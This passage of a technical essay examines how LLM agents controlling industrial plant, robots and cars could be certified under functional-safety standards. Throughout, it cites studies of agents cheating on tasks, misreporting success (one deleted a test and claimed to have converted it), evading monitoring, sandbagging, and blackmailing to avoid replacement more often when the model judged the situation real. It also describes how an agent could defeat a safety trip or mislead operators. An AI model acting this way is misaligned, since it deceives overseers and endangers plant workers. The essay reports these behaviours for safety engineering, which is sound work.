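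Analog Devices, a chip maker, attributes the difference to the annex's use of the strict end of each SIL band instead of the lenient end. The annex may do this because a single component should account for only a tenth of the failure rate allowed for the whole safety function. ISO 26262 requires less evidence because it accepts 70% confidence. For a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, this reduces the required testing from 30 million hours to 12 million.

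A popular language model could quickly pass 3 billion hours of use, but the conditions for "proven in use" exclude nearly all of that experience. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client with better records, who has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3. They object that each run, from start-up to shutdown, is one long sequence of inputs that will almost certainly never recur. The logs would predict future reliability only if future sequences followed the same distribution as the logged ones, and Ladkin and Littlewood don't see how anyone could show that.

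The annex nevertheless recommends its approach particularly for operating systems, software libraries and compilers. In the mailing-list post *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Ladkin (2015) cites this recommendation as evidence that the annex needs revising. An LLM presents the same difficulty as an operating system, because its input is also a long sequence that seldom repeats.

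### Whether an agent meets the assumptions

The formulas work only if the test inputs follow the same distribution as real use, the trials are independent, the system stays the same and the tester recognises every failure.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs be identical, not just similar. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The operating record doesn't contain that combination because ordinary users never enter it. If a new application occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail, however good its record. For the reactor, a deployer could take temperatures and pressures from years of plant logs. The text is harder to reproduce because people adapt to the agent. Operators who learn that it reads their notes may write shorter ones or start addressing it directly, and the old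 notes would then no longer represent the new use.

#### Long sequences of actions

An LLM agent's decisions are not independent, because each one depends on the text that came before. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues conclude in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) that the standard statistical bounds do not apply directly to the steps of such an agent. They list methods that tolerate some dependence, but nobody has extended these to agents whose runs vary in length.

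A deployer can avoid part of the problem by counting each batch as one trial. Ladkin and Littlewood accept software with memory if it returns to a defined initial state, since everything between two resets then counts as one input. If a batch lasts eight hours and the agent's notes are blank at the start of each, its 480 decisions form a single trial. SIL 1 still takes about 300,000 hours of testing, or 37,500 such batches.

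Testing decisions one at a time would not be equivalent to testing whole batches. An agent that gets 99.9% of isolated decisions right would complete only 62% of batches without an error if the errors were independent. In practice, errors may cluster, because an agent that misreads the recipe in the first hour may base its decisions on that mistake for the next seven.

If the agent keeps its notes from batch to batch, even whole batches are not independent. A false note that one thermometer reads five degrees high could affect every batch until somebody deletes it. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that works 65,535 times and fails on the next run because of a counter. An agent could fail just as abruptly when its notes first exceed the model's input limit and the software replaces them with a summary.

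#### Changes to the agent

The count applies to one version of the software on one kind of hardware. Sixty-nine reactors would have to run the same frozen agent continuously to collect 300,000 hours of real operation within six months, before the deployer may want to switch to a newer model. SIL 2 would require 685 reactors.

A failure rate applies to a model together with its prompt, because small changes to either can have large effects. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks and counted how often they cheated, for example by searching the internet for the published solution. They cheated in 33.0% of runs under the original prompt and 8.5% under a prompt that listed the forbidden actions and threatened disqualification, but for four of the models a stricter prompt increased cheating. Bensalem and colleagues likewise conclude that deployers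 have to estimate the probabilities again when the model changes.

#### Recognising a failure

A tester who misses half of all failures at random has to test for twice as long to support the same claim, but no amount of testing will reveal a kind of failure that the tester always misses.

Asking an agent whether it broke the rules is a poor substitute for using a judge. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asked models whether they had taken prohibited or suspicious actions during a test. The models did not consistently acknowledge attempts to cheat, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half of the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but a tester relying on their answers would still miss the failure.

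Audits of the agents' runs can also differ widely. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs under the original prompt, while earlier audits of the same benchmark reported it in 3.4% of successful runs and in 0.3% of all logs. The models and conditions also differed, so differences in auditing explain only part of the gap, but a measured failure rate does depend on how thoroughly the runs are audited.

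The reactor task is easier to judge than a cybersecurity task, because a simulator can check the outcome without relying on the agent's account. But the simulator can detect only the hazards in its equations. If it omits a decomposition reaction that starts at 140 °C, it will count a dangerous batch as a success.

#### Hostile inputs

An attacker looks for inputs that make the system fail, rather than drawing them from a fixed distribution. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a public contest in November 2026 in which people tried to make models break their rules. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least.

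Even a 0.3% success rate per attempt gives little protection against a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 231 attempts. A skilled attacker would probably need fewer, because they can learn from each attempt. Millions of operating hours provide no evidence about this risk if nobody attacked the agent during them. A safety case has to treat hostile text separately, by controlling who can send the agent messages and by assuming that some hostile text will get through.

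### Agents that recognise a test

Conventional software behaves the same way in a test as in service if it receives the same inputs. An LLM may behave differently in a test because it also responds to signs in its inputs that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments, from June 2025, gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email and an opportunity to avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This comparison groups the runs by what the model wrote, so it does not prove that the belief caused the difference, but a tester who saw only the second group would have underestimated the rate in the first about eightfold.

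If an agent showed the same gap on a reactor, a demonstrated failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour would mean an actual rate of about 8.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the agent would meet only SIL 1 when it had seemed to meet SIL 2. There is also no reason to expect the gap to stay the same at such low rates.

Newer models sometimes guess wrong about what a test is for. The trade news site Forkast describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. In a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the model tried to work out what the evaluators wanted. In about 70% of these samples, it was completely wrong about what they were measuring. A tester therefore can't just correct the results in one direction, because an agent that misjudges a test may behave worse in it than in service.

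Test campaigns tend to include so many emergencies that an agent can tell it is being tested. A reactor agent that sees a cooling failure in every third batch has good evidence that the plant is not real. A more realistic campaign would consist mostly of uneventful hours and use the plant's exact data format, but it would take longer and cost more.

Another option is to let the agent read live plant data while people run the reactor and nothing carries out its commands. The readings are real, but the agent may notice that the feed stays at 10 litres a minute after it has asked for 12. The trial also doesn't test how the agent would handle the consequences of its own mistakes, because the operators control the batch.

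### Agent failure rates measured in 2026

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan runs each variant five times. One agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

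The 0.8% cheating rate is not a SIL 2 result, although it lies between the PFD limits of 0.001 and 0.01. It is an average over very different scenarios. An agent that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%, and failures would be far more frequent in a plant where that scenario was common. Cheating is also a different event from a dangerous feed rate, since some cheating is harmless and an agent can cause a runaway while honestly trying to follow the recipe.

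Other repeated tests found higher rates. AISI ran each of five models 475 times on cybersecurity tasks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, or 43 to 67 runs per model. If a model had never cheated in 475 runs, the result would have supported a claim that its cheating rate was below about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Studies of this size can therefore expose an unreliable agent, but they are too small to support a claim above SIL 2, even if they find no failures.

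Both sets of tests put agents in situations where a shortcut is available and tempting. This is an efficient way to find faults and compare models, but the resulting rates are not field rates. The failure rate in service is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_k p_k

where w is how often each kind of situation occurs and p is the probability that the agent fails in it. The scenario tests measure some of the p values and weight them equally. Suppose an agent feeds the reactor too fast in 8% of batches in which a note misstates the recipe, and such a note turns up in one batch in 10,000. That situation adds only 8 in a million to the failure probability per batch. A situation that nobody thought of testing might add much more, so the field rate can lie on either side of the test result.

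Data from real use come closer to a field rate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research lab Transluce, examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test it could not convert and said it had converted the tests. If a session lasted an hour, either rate would be 2,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because few of these cases could have injured anyone and a reactor agent would do different work.

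Collections of incidents cannot supply the missing rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents and rates 121 of them (3.4%) as severe, but nobody knows how many sessions went well or how many failures people never reported. The reports are more useful as a source of situations for the formula above. A deployer could measure the agent's failure probability in each situation and estimate from plant records how often that situation arises. This would take far fewer runs than waiting for rare events, but the result would omit every situation missing from the list.

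## Independent safety functions around an uncertified agent

Testing can rarely support a useful failure-rate claim for an LLM agent, but the deployer can make the claim for a separate, conventional safety function. In the design that best fits today's standards, the agent runs the equipment and the safety function protects people when the agent makes a mistake. Only the safety function carries a SIL, and the agent stays at usage level C. The assessor therefore examines a sensor, a page of logic and a valve, and does not have to judge the model.

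Engineers have long used independent safety functions to protect process plants from errors by operators and ordinary controllers. With an agent, they know much less about how often these functions will have to act, and against what.

### Trips, command filters and switch-over

A shutdown trip, such as the reactor's pressure trip, responds to measured plant conditions regardless of the agent's commands. HSE advises against trips that reset themselves unless this is justified, so a person normally has to find out what happened before the agent can control the reactor again.

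A command filter sits between the agent and the valve. The simplest kind is a limiter, which reduces a request for 30 litres a minute to 20. An interlock blocks a command while some condition holds. Requirement SR-14, for example, keeps the feed shut below 60 °C, and a few lines of certified logic with their own thermometer can enforce it. The interlock releases the feed once the vessel is warm enough, so a bad command delays the batch by a few minutes rather than ruining it. A pump too small to deliver more than 20 litres a minute would be better than a limiter, because it needs no electronics.

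Some filters have to predict. If cooling fails, the unreacted ingredient in the vessel heats the batch to roughly

T_end = T + a × m

where T is the present temperature, m the mass of unreacted ingredient and a the temperature rise per kilogram. Suppose a is 0.1 °C per kg and a dangerous decomposition starts at 140 °C. At 80 °C, the vessel can then hold at most 600 kg of unreacted ingredient. The filter needs a trustworthy value for m, which no instrument measures directly. Engineers would have to calculate it from the amount fed and the heat that the cooling jacket has removed.

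A plant can also keep a simpler controller ready to take over. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the plant as long as the simple one could still recover from the current state. Decision logic checks this continuously and switches controllers before the plant leaves the recoverable region. On the reactor, the simple controller might follow a fixed recipe with a slow feed, and the formula above would give the edge of the recoverable region. If switching takes half a minute at a feed of 20 kg a minute, the logic has to start the switch at 590 kg rather than 600.

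Simplex keeps the batch going, which matters most for equipment that cannot just stop. It also leaves more to certify, because the decision logic, the switch and the simple controller are all part of the safety function.

### How agent errors change the demand rate

Suppose the pressure trip has a PFD of 0.005, which is within SIL 2, and the plant's old controller called on it 0.1 times a year. The expected frequency of a burst vessel is

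0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year

or once in 2,000 years. An agent then takes over, and its errors call on the trip once a month:

12 × 0.005 = 0.06 a year

The vessel would now burst once in about 17 years, although nobody has touched the trip.

The trip also leaves low-demand mode when demands exceed one a year, and this multiplication becomes unreliable. A PFD is an average over the time between inspections. If the trip fails dangerously once in 100 years and engineers inspect it every year, each failure leaves it out of action for half a year on average, which gives a PFD of 0.005. With a demand every month, a broken trip will usually face a dangerous pressure before the next inspection. Almost every such failure then ends in a burst, so these failures cause a burst about once in 100 years. The figure of 17 years applies to failures that can recur at each demand, such as a valve that closes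 too slowly for one pressure rise in 200.

The trip reaches only SIL 1 when judged by its hourly failure rate instead, because one dangerous failure in 100 years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Its level is one lower only because the agent needs it so often.

A limiter in front of the trip can restore the original figure. A SIL 1 limiter has a dangerous failure less than once every 11 years. If its rules cover all the agent's errors, the trip receives fewer than 0.09 demands a year, and the burst frequency falls to about 0.0004 a year. This holds only if the limiter and the trip share no parts, and if people repair the limiter as soon as the trip has acted in its place.

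Once the agent is running, the plant operator can check the assumed demand rate, because HSE expects protection systems to indicate every demand. Suppose the safety case assumes one demand every two years, and the trip acts twice in the first month. At the assumed rate, the probability of two or more demands in a month is less than one in 1,000, so the operator should take the agent out of service and redo the calculation.

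### What a plant may claim for the agent

A deployer who wants to keep the agent out of the safety-related system has to meet four conditions in clause 7.5.2.4 of IEC 61508-1. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System* reproduces IEC's own summary of them, from 2005. The plant has to:

- allow for a dangerous failure rate of the control system above 10⁻⁵ per hour;
- demonstrate adequately that the control system achieves the rate allowed for;
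- determine all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes;
- keep it separate and independent from all safety-related systems.

A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is about 0.09 failures a year, so the old controller's 0.1 demands a year was almost the lowest rate any ordinary controller may have. IEC 61511 sets the same limit in clause 8.2.2. Kenexis, a process safety consultancy, calls this probably the most disputed sentence in the standard, and says it quietly turns control loops with over-optimistic failure rates into SIL 1 safety controllers.

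For an agent, demonstrating the rate is harder than staying within the limit. HSE accepts operating experience in a similar application, a reliability analysis or data from an industry database. All three are available for conventional controllers, but an LLM agent on a reactor has no such record. The deployer can make the task easier by claiming a higher rate. Three months without a dangerous error would support a rate of 12 a year at 95% confidence, if the conditions of the trial match later use. Supporting a rate of 0.09 a year would take 34 years without a dangerous error.

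The deployer can also skip the demonstration and assume that the agent is always making a dangerous error. The trip's own hourly failure rate then has to meet the whole target. Keeping bursts to 0.0005 a year requires a trip that fails no more than 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, which is SIL 3. The deployer makes up for limited knowledge of the agent by buying a better trip, probably one with duplicate sensors and valves.

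Nobody can list all the ways a language model might reason badly, but the condition on failure modes can still be met when the agent has few outputs, because its errors can harm the plant only through them. An agent that controls only the feed and the temperature has a short list of failures: the feed can be too fast or start too early, the temperature can be too high or too low, and either setting can swing or freeze. Every extra tool makes the list longer, and nobody can complete it if the agent can run any code it likes on the plant's computers.

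An agent might also detect problems it did not cause, such as a failing cooling pump, and the deployer may want to claim risk-reduction credit for this. According to Kenexis, IEC 61511 caps the credit for an ordinary control system at a tenfold risk reduction and sets independence requirements. The deployer could not claim this credit for protection against the agent's own errors.

### Where independence fails

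The agent should have no path to the trip's logic, limits or bypass switches, and putting the trip in a separate box does not guarantee this. Many modern pressure transmitters are small computers, and HSE warns that people can inadvertently change their measuring range during maintenance. An agent with access to the maintenance software could do the same. If it made the trip's transmitter report 6 bar when the true pressure was 10 bar, the trip would still work but would act far too late. HSE suggests using such instruments in a plain analogue mode with no remote setting. A rule in the system prompt is no substitute, because Transluce found coding agents evading monitoring in ordinary use.

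The agent can also affect the trip by misleading an operator. If it wrongly reports a faulty sensor, the operator may bypass the trip to test the sensor. HSE wants plants to authorise, record and review every override. Whoever authorises one should check the sensor instead of relying on the agent's report.

The protection should also stay on site, because otherwise one network failure or stolen password could disable both the agent and the protection. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (Ali, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026), a review of control systems that run partly on remote servers, concludes that fast safety-critical loops usually need to be controlled locally.

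#### Shared causes

Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD assumes that the trip is no more likely to fail during a demand than at any other time. Suppose one demand in 50 comes from an event that also disables the trip. For instance, a maintenance crew may have calibrated the agent's pressure sensor and the trip's against the same faulty gauge. The probability that the trip fails when needed is then

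0.02 + 0.98 × 0.005 ≈ 0.025

which is five times its PFD and only SIL 1.

An agent can introduce shared causes of its own, where one mistake both creates a demand on a safety trip and disables the trip. For example, if the agent feeds the ingredients in an unusual order, solids may form and block the narrow pipe to the trip's pressure sensor.

Using a second language model to check the first provides weak protection. HSE describes duplicate control processors without diversity as "extremely vulnerable to common mode failure", and two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake on the same input. Models from different developers would differ more, but Bensalem and colleagues point out that leading models share much of their training data.

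A monitor that relies on the AI's own output has a similar weakness. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested one in a driving simulator, where a neural network had to detect pedestrians. The monitor required at least 80% confidence in any pedestrian within 30 metres, in at least 90% of the frames. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, glare, fog or obstructions, the network failed 31 times without any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In the other two, the network confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that.

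Yang and Wang propose adding a rule against such misclassifications, but the monitor could apply it only if another source, such as a separate sensor, identified the object as a pedestrian. The sample is also small. With two misses in 31, the true miss rate could be as high as 19% at 95% confidence, and SIL 1 requires a rate below 10%.

#### Hazards that the protection notices too late

Pressure rises late in a runaway reaction, when closing the feed may no longer stop it. An agent that feeds too fast into a cold vessel can therefore cause an accident that a working pressure trip cannot prevent.

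The plant needs earlier signals, and HSE recommends measuring each fault as directly as possible. A flow meter on the cooling water is better than a signal that the pump has stopped, because water can also stop flowing for other reasons. The stirrer's torque is more useful than its speed, because the shaft keeps turning if the blades fall off.

Some errors are hard to detect from instrument readings. If the agent opens the valve of the wrong storage tank, for example, temperature and pressure may look normal until the reaction starts. Where wrong quantities could set off an unintended reaction, HSE wants a safeguard other than the control system. One such safeguard, a measuring tank that holds only 20 tonnes, would have prevented an accident in which an operator seems to have loaded 30 tonnes.

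#### Equipment without a simple safe state

The reactor's safe state requires both a closed feed and running cooling water. The pump, the water supply and their electricity are therefore part of the safety function, and HSE expects them to be as dependable as the rest of it. Stopping can also be unsafe, for example when a robot arm is pressing somebody against a wall.

### Commands that are safe in one state and dangerous in another

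A filter often cannot judge a command from its text alone. "Switch the heater on" is harmless when a tank is at 40 °C and dangerous at 92 °C. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested how well language models judge such commands to industrial controllers. It cites an existing system in which an LLM changes the settings of a spray-coating machine with no safety check between the model and the machine.

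A filter that receives only the text has the same input whether the command is safe or dangerous, so a fixed answer is wrong in one of the two cases. Choosing at random does no better. If the filter allows the command with probability q, it is right with probability q in the safe case and 1 − q in the dangerous one, so it still gets exactly one of the two right on average.

The study used 15 pairs of cases from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair combined one command with two machine states that required opposite answers, and in 12 pairs the states differed in a single value. The filling station's rules came from a real controller program, and the others were written for the study. Four open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters judged each case from the text alone, then with the machine's rules added, and then with the current state added as well. Each model answered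 five times, and its most frequent answer was used. A pair counted as correct only if both answers were right.

| Model | Pairs solved: text only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

Without the state, the two prompts in a pair were identical, so the few successes were luck. With the state, Llama 3.1 8B still denied 94% of the commands. When the researchers swapped the two states in each pair, Mistral Small correctly reversed both answers in 14 pairs, which confirms that it was responding to the state values.

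Ordinary accuracy scores would have been misleading. Given only the text, Mistral 7B allowed every command and scored 34%, while Mistral Small denied every command and scored 66%. Neither model could tell dangerous cases from safe ones, and their scores differed only because 33 of the 50 test cases were dangerous.

Rules alone help with commands that are wrong in every state. When given the permitted ranges, Mistral 7B rejected 32 of 35 out-of-range commands, up from 8. Commercial-style content filters, which look for harmful text, were little use for commands whose danger depended on the state. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands in this group. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but it also flagged 26 of 49 ordinary commands.

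The models were small by current standards, and a leading model would probably use the state better, but no model can use a temperature it does not receive. An ordinary program that applied the rules to the state solved all 15 pairs. The rules and the state were therefore enough to decide every case, so a deployer can leave these decisions to code that an assessor can certify. The result does not show that the program would be safe on a real machine, because the same rules defined the right answers.

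The filter's readings have to come from trusted sensors, since a message such as "the vessel is at 80 °C, start the feed" may be wrong. The state can also change after the check. If the filter approves a feed at 61 °C and the vessel cools to 59 °C while the valve opens, the approval is out of date. An interlock avoids this by checking the temperature for as long as the feed is open. Taukoor and colleagues also gave the models clean, complete and current readings, which a real plant does not always have.

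### Layers linked by probabilistic contracts

In May 2026, Bensalem and colleagues proposed putting three certified layers around an agent. They argue that a single guardrail cannot cover everything, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. On the reactor, the layers might work like this:

- The user layer checks the agent's plan before it takes any readings from the plant. It asks whether an authorised person requested the batch and whether the plan follows the recipe.
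- The operational layer compares the plant's current state with the conditions for which engineers certified the system, such as working sensors and running cooling.
- The functional layer enforces limits while the plan runs, as a limiter or trip does.

Each layer has a contract, which states that if an assumption holds, a guarantee holds with a certain probability. One layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

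Let p_U, p_O and p_F be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. The system counts as safe only if all three do. The probability that at least one fails cannot exceed the sum of the three failure probabilities, so

P(safe) ≥ 1 − (1 − p_U) − (1 − p_O) − (1 − p_F) = p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

This bound holds even if the failures are related. An exact value requires more information:

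P(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU

Here p_O|U is the probability that the operational guarantee holds given that the user guarantee holds, and p_F|OU is the probability that the functional guarantee holds given that the operational and user guarantees both hold.

Bensalem and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that visits residents in a care home. With probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the bound is 0.77. If the early checks remove plans that would have caused trouble later, the conditional probabilities might be 0.94 and 0.96, and the exact formula gives 0.857.

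Even 0.857 means one failure in seven tasks, while SIL 1 allows fewer than one in ten. The numbers are only illustrative, but the structure is demanding because every layer has to work, so the failure probabilities add. With an agent and an independent trip, an accident happens only if both fail, so the probabilities multiply. A strong layer also cannot make up for a weak one. If the operational probability falls to 0.75, the bound drops to 0.62, and raising the other two to 0.99 only lifts it to 0.73.

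The proposal leaves three problems open. The first is estimating the probabilities. An agent's steps depend on one another, which rules out the standard statistical bounds, and the uncertainties of the three estimates add up. Even if trials were independent, a deployer claiming a total failure probability of 0.001 at 95% confidence might allot each layer a third of that probability and a third of the 5% chance of error. Each layer would then need about 12,300 failure-free trials, compared with 2,995 for a single component. If one model serves several layers, they may also fail together. The bound is still valid then, but it may be too pessimistic to be useful.

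Another problem is gradual change in the plant or the agent. A classical contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. If the reactor's contract assumes cooling water at 15 °C or below, it is void at 15.1 °C. Bensalem and colleagues want guarantees that weaken in proportion to the violation, which requires measuring the violation's size. That is easy for temperatures, but nobody has a suitable measure for the meaning of a plan. For example, "start the feed" and "do not start the feed" differ by only two words but have opposite meanings.

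The remaining problem is that the user layer checks a request from one person, but not messages from other agents. A scheduling agent might wrongly report that the vessel has been cleaned, and the reactor agent might act on that report. A proposed further layer would trace each instruction back to a verified person.

The argument for three layers also covers more than functional safety. Whether a vessel bursts depends on its contents, temperature and pressure, not on who authorised the batch. If a trip can detect every physical hazard in time, the functional layer is enough to prevent injuries. Where a trip cannot do so, as with the wrong storage tank, the earlier checks become safety functions too. Conventional code can compare quantities with a recipe and cooling flow with a limit, so an assessor could certify those checks under existing standards. A layer that must interpret an operator's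 intent would probably need a language model, and certifying that model would be as hard as certifying the agent.

### Industrial robots

Industrial robots suit this design because most of them can safely stop. ISO 10218, their main safety standard, covers the robot itself in Part 1 and complete robot installations in Part 2. The 2025 edition states the requirements for individual safety functions more explicitly, such as emergency stops and limits on the arm's speed and working area. It also incorporates the rules for robots that share a space with people, including limits on contact forces, and adds cybersecurity requirements. The cybersecurity requirements matter when an agent could otherwise change a robot's safety settings over the network.

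Robot safety functions commonly have to reach performance level d, which corresponds to between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the same range as SIL 2. The functions have to work whatever program moves the arm, so an LLM could choose the arm's path without needing its own performance level.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a protective architecture that the German research institute developed for Hitachi. A simulated robot arm had to move a block to a target without hitting a worker, who entered the shared space in different ways. The program that planned the movements was trained by reinforcement learning and was not a language model. Its training did not guarantee safety. The institute started from a list of general AI risk factors, worked out how each affected this system and chose countermeasures that operate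 while the robot runs. These countermeasures form an "AI safety envelope" around the planning program.

In 10,000 simulated scenarios, every countermeasure increased the share that ended safely, and combining them all worked better than using any one alone. The envelope sometimes intervened when the arm would have finished safely without help. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable but gives no figures for safety or productivity. Even 10,000 scenarios without a collision would support only a claim that the failure probability is below about 0.0003 per scenario. At one scenario a minute, that is 0.018 per hour, or 18,000 times the upper limit for performance level d. The simulation helps in choosing countermeasures, but any claim to a performance level has to be based on conventionally engineered safety functions.

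An LLM can also help to design the protection without running in it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, had a model read ISO 13849-1 and turn its requirements into a rule for engineers to verify:

d ≥ v_max × T_stop + 1.5 × d_brake

Here d is the distance between the person and the robot, v_max their highest relative speed, T_stop the time from taking a camera image to sending the stop signal, and d_brake the robot's longest braking distance. With a speed of 2 metres a second, a delay of 0.1 seconds and a braking distance of 0.2 metres, the person must be at least half a metre away. A fixed program applies the rule while the robot runs. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, argues for a similar division of work, in which language models help write the rules but formal methods enforce them.

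The rule does not protect a person whom the system fails to detect, and in this prototype a neural network finds people in the camera images. Two computers run in parallel so that one can protect the worker if the other breaks down. This is the idea behind Category 3 of ISO 13849, under which a single fault must not disable the safety function. But if both computers run the same network, both may miss the same person. Huang and colleagues aim for performance level d, but the prototype is not certified. Manufacturers already sell laser scanners certified for that level. These scanners measure the distance to any object without having to recognise it as a person.

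## Road vehicles and hazards that arise without a fault

A neural network can miss a worker in a camera image even when it runs as its developers built it. An industrial robot can usually avoid this hazard by detecting people with a laser scanner and stopping its arm. Cars operate in far more varied surroundings and cannot always stop safely, so the car industry has a separate standard for hazards that arise without a fault.

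### Malfunctions and functional insufficiencies

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a car's electrical and electronic systems malfunction. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), a draft for the next edition, excludes the "nominal performance" of these systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is wrong.

Suppose a driver on a motorway says "Slow down and move to the right lane", one of the 30 commands that Feakins and colleagues tested, and the car moves left. The cause could be a random hardware failure, such as a loose connector garbling the microphone signal, or a systematic failure, such as a programmer swapping two entries in a table of manoeuvres. ISO 26262 covers both. But the LLM may also have misinterpreted the command while its weights, code and computer all worked as built, in which case there would be no fault for engineers to repair.

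ISO 26262's definition of a malfunction includes behaviour that departs from the design intent, so a strict reader could still call this a malfunction, because the designers intended the car to move right. That reading helps very little in practice, because the standard's methods find faults by comparing a product with its specification, and nobody can specify the right response to every way of asking for a lane change.

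ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault, under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Such hazards occur when a triggering condition turns a functional insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. The insufficiency can lie in the specification, for instance if nobody decided what the car should do when the right lane is about to end. It can also lie in performance, as when the model misreads a clear sentence. In one of Yang and Wang's simulated drives, the car turned a corner into low sun. Glare saturated the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the network missed a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The glare was the triggering condition, and the network's inability to cope with it was the insufficiency.

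ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance is an example outside that scope. A spoken command to change lanes falls within it because a lane change depends on knowing where the other cars are, but a spoken request for more heating does not.

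### Applying ISO 21448 to a lane command

The team first specifies the function, including the roads, speeds and commands it accepts. It then identifies the hazardous behaviour, which here is moving into an occupied lane, and looks for triggering conditions. A first list might include these:

- The driver says "Right, slow down", and the model takes the first word as a direction.
- The speech recogniser drops half the sentence.
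- A passenger or the radio says something that sounds like a command.
- The driver changes their mind halfway through, as in "left, no, right".

The team can change the design to address each one. For example, the car might announce "moving right" and wait for the driver to confirm with the indicator stalk, which would address most of this list but be somewhat less convenient.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the team knows about them. Engineers can test known hazardous scenarios one by one and make them harmless, but they can only search for unknown ones, by driving or simulating under realistic conditions, and estimate the remaining risk. If users requested each manoeuvre with a touch-screen button, there would be fairly few unknown scenarios. There are many more when users can speak in their own words, because people keep finding new ways to phrase a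 request.

The acceptance criterion states how much remaining risk is tolerable. An annex to ISO 21448 connects it to the car's behaviour with a formula:

A = R × P_E × P_C × P_S

A is the acceptable rate of harm, and R is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. P_E is the probability that the behaviour occurs in a situation where it can cause harm, P_C is the probability that nobody then prevents the accident, and P_S is the probability that the accident causes harm of the severity in question.

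Suppose the maker accepts one serious injury from wrong lane changes in 100 million hours of driving. Suppose also that another car occupies the lane one time in ten, that the driver fails to correct the mistake one time in ten, and that half of the collisions cause serious injury. (All these figures are invented.) Then

R = 10⁻⁸ / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5) = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

or one wrong lane change in 500,000 hours. If drivers give two lane commands an hour, the car may get one in a million wrong, and showing this at 95% confidence takes about 3 million commands without an error.

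A separate checker that blocks moves into occupied lanes greatly reduces the testing the LLM needs. If the checker misses one occupied lane in 1,000, and its misses are independent of the LLM's errors, the LLM can be allowed to get one command in 1,000 wrong. About 3,000 test commands would then be enough, provided they resemble what drivers really say.

### Deriving an ASIL

Under ISO 26262, the team grades a hazard by rating the hazardous event on three scales and looking up the ASIL in a table, not by using an injury rate.

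| Rating | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare situation | At least 99% of drivers avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Less than 1% of driving time | 90 to 99% avoid harm |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | 1 to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% avoid harm |
| 4 | – | More than 10% of driving time | – |

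Adding the three ratings gives the same result as the table. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is QM ("quality management"), which means ordinary quality control is enough and ISO 26262 sets no safety requirements. Exposure refers to the driving situation, not how often the system fails, so a more accurate model does not lower the ASIL.

| Hazardous event | Who can intervene | S + E + C | Level |
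|---|---|---|---|
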